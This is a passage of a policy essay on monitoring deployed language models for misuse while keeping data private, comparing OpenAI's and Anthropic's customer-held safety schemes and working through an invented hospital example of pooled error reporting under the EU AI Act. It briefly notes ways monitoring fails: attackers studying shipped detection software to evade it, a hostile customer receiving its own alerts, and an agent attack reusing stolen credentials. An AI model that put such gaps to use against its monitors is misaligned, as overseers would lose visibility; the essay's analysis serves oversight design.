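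*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs. Updates matter because a new version of the analysis program could release more than the old one. Tetali proposes hardware protection and attestation, which could let a customer check which version is running. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention whether Private Safety Processing uses either.

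A customer also has no guarantee that it can keep this arrangement for every future model. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after written notice. It then offers two other arrangements:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted conversations on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.
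- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI uses this when it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

In August, OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and release a technical white paper in September. By late November, its documentation cited a white paper and a setup guide for customer-controlled storage. Neither the announcement nor the documentation lists the alert categories, defines the severity levels or reports how often alerts are wrong. Without those details, it is hard to judge how much an alert's category and severity reveal about a customer, or how much OpenAI can learn from them.

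### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

According to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), Reuters reported the day after OpenAI's preview that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from businesses that found it hard to use the models with sensitive information.

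Until EFS was ready, eligible customers received ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. This fits poorly with Anthropic's case for the June rule. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, yet it was prepared to serve these customers for months without doing so. It may have judged established companies less likely to cause harm than unknown ones, but one of the dangers it cites is stolen keys, which can come from any company.

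EFS entered public beta in late November, when *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that businesses could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system handles a suspicious pattern.

In the thief's case, the conversations would go to the bank's cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse a rolling window of this traffic and create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff would collect the report from their storage or through an API, and could feed it into the software they already use to track security alerts. They would then investigate the stolen key themselves.

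Amazon runs the safeguards for Bedrock customers and keeps the data within its environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon doesn't share retained conversations with the companies that make the models. In June, by contrast, customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon gives EFS-eligible customers ordinary zero data retention until December 31, 2026. After that, it will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

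Monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to read them, so it has access to the text even when the customer holds the encryption keys. With Anthropic's customer-managed keys, the customer keeps the key in its own cloud account, Anthropic's systems use it, and the cloud provider's audit log records each use. The customer can therefore see when those systems used its key, but the log wouldn't include the monitoring software's findings.

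| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic, for direct customers | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms |
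| Who investigates an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff receive | Flagged conversations | Category and severity | No conversations; the announcement doesn't specify anything else |

### What reaches Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. It doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a copy of each flag, its category or a running count of flags.

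Anthropic's other documents only partly settle what it receives and keeps under EFS. Under its zero-retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If that also applies to EFS, the company may receive something similar to OpenAI's category and severity. Ordinary ZDR also lets Anthropic keep flagged sessions for up to two years, but its technical documentation doesn't make clear whether this right extends to EFS. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic, reports that neither the company nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage. A bank would want its contract to specify which statement takes precedence.

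A customer can choose any combination of the protections: its own storage, its own keys, and fully automated review. A bank that chose only its own storage might still have Anthropic's staff reviewing flagged conversations.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with the stolen key. If the customer is a front for an attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI would still receive a category and severity and could close the account. Anthropic might be able to do the same using retained classifier results, but its announcement doesn't describe how. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's application page, says the company checks each organisation's eligibility before granting access, which it doesn't guarantee.

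### The terms customers set

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including banks, health companies, law firms and manufacturers. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's account of these discussions is the best published evidence of what businesses with closed deployments will accept.

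Many of these businesses already monitored their own staff for insider threats and wanted help monitoring AI agents, but they were less willing to let Anthropic hold the data. A company that trusts another vendor with sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Storing the data in a cloud account the company already uses avoids much of that work.

The companies also wanted their own staff to review flagged conversations. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information and reports on drug safety, and these companies already have people trained and cleared to handle them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a banking representative on the remaining questions, including what automated review could access and "under what conditions a human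 is ever permitted to look".

Wells Fargo said of the result, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." This is encouraging for anyone who wants to analyze usage in private conversations, because some very cautious companies agreed to let an outside developer's software read their text as long as they kept the text and decided which people could see it.

The comments come from a promotional announcement, though, and mostly from companies that helped design the product. The companies are also large enough to negotiate with Anthropic. Help Net Security notes that under EFS customers have to staff the alert queue themselves, and a small hospital may not have a security team to do that.

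The deal was also unusually attractive to customers, who got access to Anthropic's most capable models and help in spotting stolen credentials. A developer that asked customers to report how often its model makes mistakes would be offering a better model later in return, and their competitors might get it too. A bank that accepts monitoring for cyberattacks could reasonably refuse to provide a weekly report on what its staff ask the model.

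Some critics thought customers had given up too much. Popular AI, writing before the official announcement, argued that moving a mandatory copy does not eliminate it. The Stack observed that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Under ordinary ZDR nobody has to keep a copy, but under EFS one has to exist for a while, and someone could steal it or demand it in a lawsuit. In this setting, "zero data retention" now means that the developer doesn't retain the data.

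Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills customers for storage and for moving data. Customers using EFS also can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's service for large batches of requests or run sessions on its hosted agent service. A company that sorts 100,000 documents overnight in batches would have to send them another way or use a different arrangement.

### What an alert tells a developer

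These systems are designed to detect rare, severe events. Aggregates are less suited to this than to any other use of deployment data. The systems can flag one dangerous pattern among millions of requests, but they look only for certain harms, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and agents that exceed their authority.

A system designed to detect misuse would not have flagged the mix-up over pounds in Maria's question about an antibiotic dose, even if the answer had been lethal. An answer that is merely poor is even further from misuse.

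An alert also doesn't describe a pattern of use. Suppose OpenAI receives 40 cyberattack alerts in October and 80 in November, after releasing a new model. It serves the model, so it can count the requests and calculate the alert rate. But it can't tell from the alerts whether attacks became more common, the new model attracted more security researchers, or the classifier started flagging ordinary work as hacking.

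The customers could help answer that question without sharing any text. If each reported whether an alert had been a real problem or a false alarm, and 70 of the 80 turned out to be false, OpenAI would know that the classifier needed work. A breakdown by topic might show which kinds of ordinary work triggered the false alarms. Neither company's announcement describes routine reporting like this. OpenAI lets customers send information when they appeal, but a customer that closes a false alarm itself has little reason to appeal.

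Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under EFS, the customer's staff learn which flags were false. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. That protects customers but leaves Anthropic with less information for improving the safeguards.

Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case supports the argument for looking across requests, but it doesn't show that either system would have caught the attack. To show that, the companies would need to publish test results or at least count how many alerts customers confirmed.

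### When the developer doesn't serve the model

Both systems depend on a developer or cloud company running the model. That company already handles each request, so it can apply the monitoring and update it as attackers change their methods. It can also make monitoring a condition of access. For example, Anthropic's API returns an error when an organisation requests Fable 5 without setting up the required retention.

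Bedrock shows that the developer doesn't have to operate the safeguards itself. Similar software could perhaps run next to a self-hosted model and send alerts over the model's network link. But the developer would have to give the customer its detection software, which an attacker at the customer's site could study and learn to evade.

On an air-gapped system, the same software could alert the customer's security staff but not the developer, and it might miss attacks discovered since its last update. If the customer ignored an alert, the developer couldn't suspend the account.

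Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the monitoring software out altogether. The developer has no API through which to refuse them access.

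## A worked example: a self-hosted deployment that shares only aggregates

A developer would not learn from a misuse alert that its model gives children the wrong doses. The customer would need to send a different kind of report, and an invented example shows what that report could contain.

Forty hospitals each run the same large language model on their own servers. At each hospital, 2,500 staff use the model and have a total of 50,000 conversations with it a month, which makes 2 million a month across all forty. The developer receives none of these conversations, but the hospitals have agreed to send it one pooled report a month.

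### From conversation to report

1. The developer and the hospitals agree on questions with fixed answers. One asks what the user wanted, with answers such as "calculate a dose" and "write a discharge letter", plus "other". Another asks what the model got wrong, with 30 kinds of mistake, plus "other mistake" and "nothing notable".
2. Each night, the hospital's own model answers these questions about the day's conversations.
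3. Hospital staff read a sample, correct the labels, and look through "other mistake" for problems missing from the list.
4. A reviewer who knows what the hospital has to keep confidential approves each total or withholds it.
5. Each hospital adds a little noise and random masks to its totals, then sends them to a body that the hospitals run jointly. The masks cancel, so the body can read only the sums.
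6. The body drops any sum below 50 and sends the rest to the developer and the hospitals.

When a hospital withholds a line, it should give a reason, as Anthropic did when it redacted or removed clusters before giving outside researchers their results. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the count was withheld or was zero. The report should also state how many hospitals contributed to each sum, because 200 cases from 25 hospitals is a higher rate per hospital than 200 cases from 40.

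The noise in step 5 would normally protect the member of staff who typed the question, but a patient often has more to lose, and several staff may ask about the same patient. If the noise gives each member of staff ε = 1, a patient whom 12 of them discuss gets ε = 12, a weaker guarantee. The hospital can prevent this by matching conversations to patient record numbers and limiting how much any one patient can add to the totals. The developer couldn't do this, but the hospital already holds both the conversations and the patient records.

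### Four faults

Suppose the model has four faults that month, and each case involves a different member of staff and a different patient.

- In 1% of conversations, it leaves a changed medicine out of a discharge letter.
- In one conversation in 10,000, it recommends more than twice the right dose for a child, usually because it has read a weight in pounds as kilograms. Nobody knows the cause yet.
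- Three times, at two hospitals, it tells staff that a fatal combination of drugs is safe.
- One hospital has fine-tuned its copy, meaning that it trained the model further on its own letters. That copy now invents follow-up appointments in 2% of conversations.

The hospitals could apply the minimum of 50 either before or after they pool their totals.

| Fault | Cases | Each hospital drops counts below 50 | The joint body drops sums below 50 |
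|---|---|---|---|
| Missing medicine | 500 per hospital, 20,000 in all | Visible | Visible |
| Child's dose too high | About 5 per hospital, 200 in all | Deleted everywhere | Visible |
| Fatal combination | 3 in all | Deleted | Deleted |
| Invented appointments | 1,000, all at one hospital | Visible, if hospitals report separately | Mixed in with other hospitals' errors |

The order determines whether the developer learns of the dosing fault. If each hospital deletes its own five cases, the developer gets 40 reports that omit a fault that occurred 200 times. Lowering the hospitals' minimum to 10 would hardly help. Only about one hospital would have 10 or more cases by chance, and on average 14 of the 200 cases would reach the developer.

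Hospitals have good reason to delete small counts before sending them, since five cases at a named hospital may identify five families. Pooling the counts first is safe only if nobody else can read a hospital's small counts before they are combined, which is the purpose of the masks.

The noise has little effect on a sum of 200. If each patient and each member of staff can add to at most five of the counts, noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 7, so the published figure would usually be between 186 and 214. Chance has a larger effect, since the true number of cases would vary by about 14 from month to month even if the model and its users stayed the same.

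### False alarms

A count of 200 assumes that the hospitals' models flag every wrong dose and nothing else. If they caught every real case but also raised a false alarm in one conversation in 1,000, they would add 2,000 false alarms to the 200 real cases. The developer would see a count of 2,200, and fixing the fault completely would lower it only to 2,000.

The hospitals can check the flagged conversations, which the developer can't open. Each hospital would have about 55 to check. At three minutes per conversation, that would take one person less than three hours a month, and the pooled count would then cover only confirmed cases. For the missing medicines, checking a sample would be enough, because 2,000 false alarms matter much less next to 20,000 real cases.

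### Finding a fault that isn't on the list

The report will include a count of the dosing fault only if the fault is on the list. Suppose it isn't, and each hospital's model has marked 1,500 conversations "other mistake", including that hospital's five cases of the fault.

If a staff member at each hospital reads 200 of those at random, about 20 of the 40 readers will see at least one of the wrong doses. Most of them will see only one, which looks like an isolated mistake. The hospitals would discover the pattern only by comparing what their readers found.

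The staff could therefore write a one-line note on each serious mistake, such as "dose far too high for a child", without patient details, and send it to the joint body. Across the 40 hospitals, they would write about 27 notes on the dosing fault. The body could tell the developer about any problem that at least five hospitals had described, and add it to the next month's list. From then on, the hospitals would count all 200 cases instead of only the 27 that staff had read.

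Software could do some of this. Lagzdin and Ramage expect systems like Google's to gain private clustering that outsiders can verify. The hospitals could then group their "other mistakes" inside protected hardware. But they would have to send out summaries of individual conversations, and some hospitals would refuse even if the summaries were encrypted.

### A fault at one hospital

Invented details in letters were already a known problem, with about 250 cases a month at each hospital, or 10,000 in all. The fine-tuned copy adds another 1,000 a month. The developer sees a 10% rise, far too large to be chance, and may look for a fault in its latest update, even though the update did not cause the rise.

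The joint body could publish separate sums for hospitals that have changed the model and those that haven't. If six hospitals run fine-tuned copies, and their sum rises from 1,500 to 2,500 while the sum for the other 34 stays at 8,500, the fine-tuning is a likely cause. The sums don't reveal which hospital's count rose. But if only one hospital had fine-tuned its copy, the separate sum would be that hospital's own count.

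The hospital might find the problem before the developer does, because it also receives the pooled report and can see that its own rate is 2.5% while the average is 0.55%. This gives hospitals a reason to take part, since a hospital working alone would have nothing to compare its figures with.

### Explaining a rise without a transcript

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with models that it ran itself. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. The company's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic adds that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Its users could still send in a bad conversation through the feedback button, which a hospital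 nurse would usually have no right to do.

The developer of the hospitals' model can send questions instead. After seeing 200 wrong doses for children, it might ask the hospitals to sort all their conversations about children's doses by drug, age, and unit of weight (pounds or kilograms). Suppose there are 100,000 of these conversations.

| Weight in the conversation | Conversations | Wrong doses | Error rate |
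|---|---|---|---|
| In pounds | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| In kilograms | 98,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

These counts almost settle the cause, and nobody outside the hospitals has read a conversation. But the developer had to think to ask about units. A doctor who read one hospital's five cases side by side would probably notice the pounds within minutes. It may therefore be best to start by asking hospital staff an open question about what these cases have in common.

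The developer also can't ask about everything at once. Five yes-or-no questions combined would split the cases into 32 groups, and with 200 cases, at most four groups could reach the minimum of 50. Asking one question at a time avoids this, though each answer uses up more of the privacy budget and may take another month to approve.

Hospitals can also run test questions about invented patients. The results contain nothing about real people, so each hospital can send its own score without pooling it with other hospitals' scores. The developer might send 100 dosing questions that give weights in pounds. If the model gets 9% of such questions wrong, the chance that it answers all 100 correctly is less than one in 10,000.

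The developer could run the same questions on its own copy of the model, which should be enough to reproduce the pounds error. This wouldn't reproduce the invented appointments, because the developer doesn't have the fine-tuned copy. It also doesn't have each hospital's standing instructions to the model or link to patient records, either of which could cause a fault.

The developer can use the same questions to check a fix. If 100 questions produce no errors, that shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, which is still practical if a program can check the doses. The monthly total then shows whether the fix also works on real questions. A fall from 200 cases to 20 would be clear evidence that it does, but a fall to 180 could be chance.

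If the developer still can't find the cause, a hospital may choose to send it an example. Removing names from a real conversation may not be enough, since a rare disease and an unusual treatment can identify a patient. An invented exchange is safer, but the hospital should first confirm that it produces the same error. If the model makes the mistake 9% of the time, the hospital has to run the exchange about 25 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

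### A separate route for single severe events

None of this would alert the developer to the three fatal drug combinations. Three cases in 2 million conversations are too few to show a trend, and the noise alone is more than twice as large. The hospitals need to report such cases individually.

Hospitals' existing systems for reporting patient harm miss a great deal. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked for known cases of harm in hospitals' own records and found that hospitals had failed to capture half of them (*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the finding comes from surveys about 266 harm events among Medicare patients, which 154 hospitals returned. A companion HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*,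 found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 captured events they were required to report to outside authorities.

At those rates, the developer would hear about any one fatal combination roughly one time in six, and would have about a 42% chance of hearing about at least one of the three. These estimates are rough, because 15 events is a very small sample and the inspectors were studying harm of all kinds, not errors by AI models.

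An automatic check could make dangerous advice more likely to be caught because it doesn't depend on a nurse noticing that an answer is wrong. The hospital's model could check every conversation for dangerous advice and alert the hospital's safety officer, much as the customer-held monitoring systems of 2026 do for misuse. The officer would read the conversation and, if the danger was real, send the developer the names of the drugs, the wrong answer and the model version. The developer could get a test question to all 40 hospitals the next day.

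Even a short report like that can identify a patient if a death has been in the local news. Sending it through the joint body would hide which hospital it came from.

### Whether the totals are complete

If the developer relies on these reports, it needs some assurance that they are accurate. Attestation can show which program produced a hospital's totals, but not that the hospital gave the program every conversation.

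Attestation is also not fully ready for this purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use. It rates attestation that a model ran inside protected hardware as "near-term", roughly two to three years away, because the hardware exists but the big vendors don't yet offer it as part of their model services. Ansari treats models that people run locally as a gap in the evidence, and finds that the mechanisms work as rated only if the deployer cooperates. A deployer that doesn't cooperate could subvert the attestation or lie about which model it is running.

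A simple meter would catch many omissions. All four vendors that Ansari studied already produce a usage record for each request, and software on a hospital's server could keep a similar count. If the meter shows 50,000 conversations and the report covers 41,000, someone has to account for the other 9,000. A hospital that wanted to cheat could still tamper with the meter or fill the gap with dull, invented conversations.

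If a usage report is incomplete, carelessness seems a more likely cause than fraud. The emergency department might run its own copy of the model, or one ward's software might delete conversations before the nightly analysis. Hospitals can similarly miss half of all patient harm without anybody lying about it.

An auditor with ordinary staff accounts could measure how many mistakes the hospital's report misses. The auditor would plant 100 conversations with known mistakes during the month, then ask how many the hospital had counted. If it counted 80, the report probably misses about a fifth of mistakes of that kind. The test measures the combined effect of lost conversations and poor grading, but only in the departments where the auditor planted conversations.

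A meter and an auditor can't correct for hospitals that never joined. Suppose 24 of the 40 hospitals take part and average three dosing errors each per month, while the other 16 average eight. The developer receives a monthly count of 72, scales it up to 40 hospitals, and estimates 120 errors. The true number is 200. More months of data from the same 24 hospitals would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

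The gap could have an ordinary cause, such as the big children's hospitals having the strictest lawyers. The developer could ask the absent hospitals for a few facts that reveal nothing about patients, such as how many children they treat, and adjust its estimate. It could also ask them to run the test questions, which a hospital might agree to even if it won't share totals from real conversations.

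### Who pays

Staff time costs far more than computing. At Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 prices, analysing 50,000 conversations would cost a hospital about $24 a month. Reading 200 "other mistakes" and 55 possible dosing errors takes staff about 13 hours a month, and approving the report might take another four. At $60 an hour, that is about $1,000 a month for each hospital, or nearly half a million dollars a year for all 40. Each further rare fault that needs full checking adds almost three hours a month per hospital.

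The hospitals would pay for work that mostly benefits the developer and its other customers. They would learn about faults in a tool they depend on, and the fine-tuned copy shows that this information can be useful. But a hospital could refuse to join and still get the corrected model, so many would probably wait for others to do the work.

The simplest way for the developer to pay hospitals would be a discount on the model. Paying for every fault they report would encourage them to exaggerate, and paying for a finished report would encourage them to rush. Tying the discount to their results on the planted conversations would reward them for finding real faults.

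### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some of this information may have to be shared anyway. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

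According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the data "may be provided by deployers", which include hospitals that use the system. The article doesn't require conversations, so pooled totals could count if they let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article exempts police forces from sharing sensitive operational data but has no such exemption for hospitals.

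The Act's monitoring duty covers only systems it classes as high-risk. A tool that drafts letters probably wouldn't be covered, but one that recommends doses could be if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The duty belongs to the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. If a software company builds the dosing tool on somebody else's model, the data goes to the software company, and the duty doesn't require it to pass any on to the model's developer. A hospital that built its own tool on downloaded weights could be the provider itself.

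A law known as the AI Omnibus changed the timetable in July 2026. The dates below come from its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act begins to apply in general |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
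| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even if they are older |

It isn't clear when Article 72 takes effect for a medical device. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry *European Union* treats it as in force since August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72 is in the ninth. However, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that high-risk systems in regulated products follow the 2028 date. The postponed chapter contains both the test for which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to monitor against until 2028.

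The postponed chapter also covers hospitals, so the Act does not require them to supply data until August 2028, even if providers already have to collect it. Older systems stay exempt after that unless their design changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. A developer that keeps releasing corrected versions could therefore lose the exemption.

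The template may determine whether usage totals are enough. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance. Makers of medical devices can add the new monitoring to the system they already run under medical device law, if it protects people equally well. They might then include usage totals from hospitals in an existing safety report.

Once the hospitals' duties begin, they will resemble the separate route for severe events. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs would help answer follow-up questions if they include the text of conversations.

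The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, so a potentially fatal drug combination that a pharmacist caught in time would probably not qualify. Another rule may cover it. A hospital with reason to think that normal use of the system could endanger people must tell the provider and the authorities, and must stop using the system. That would inform the developer quickly, but a hospital that relies on the model every day may be slow to conclude that it has found such a danger.
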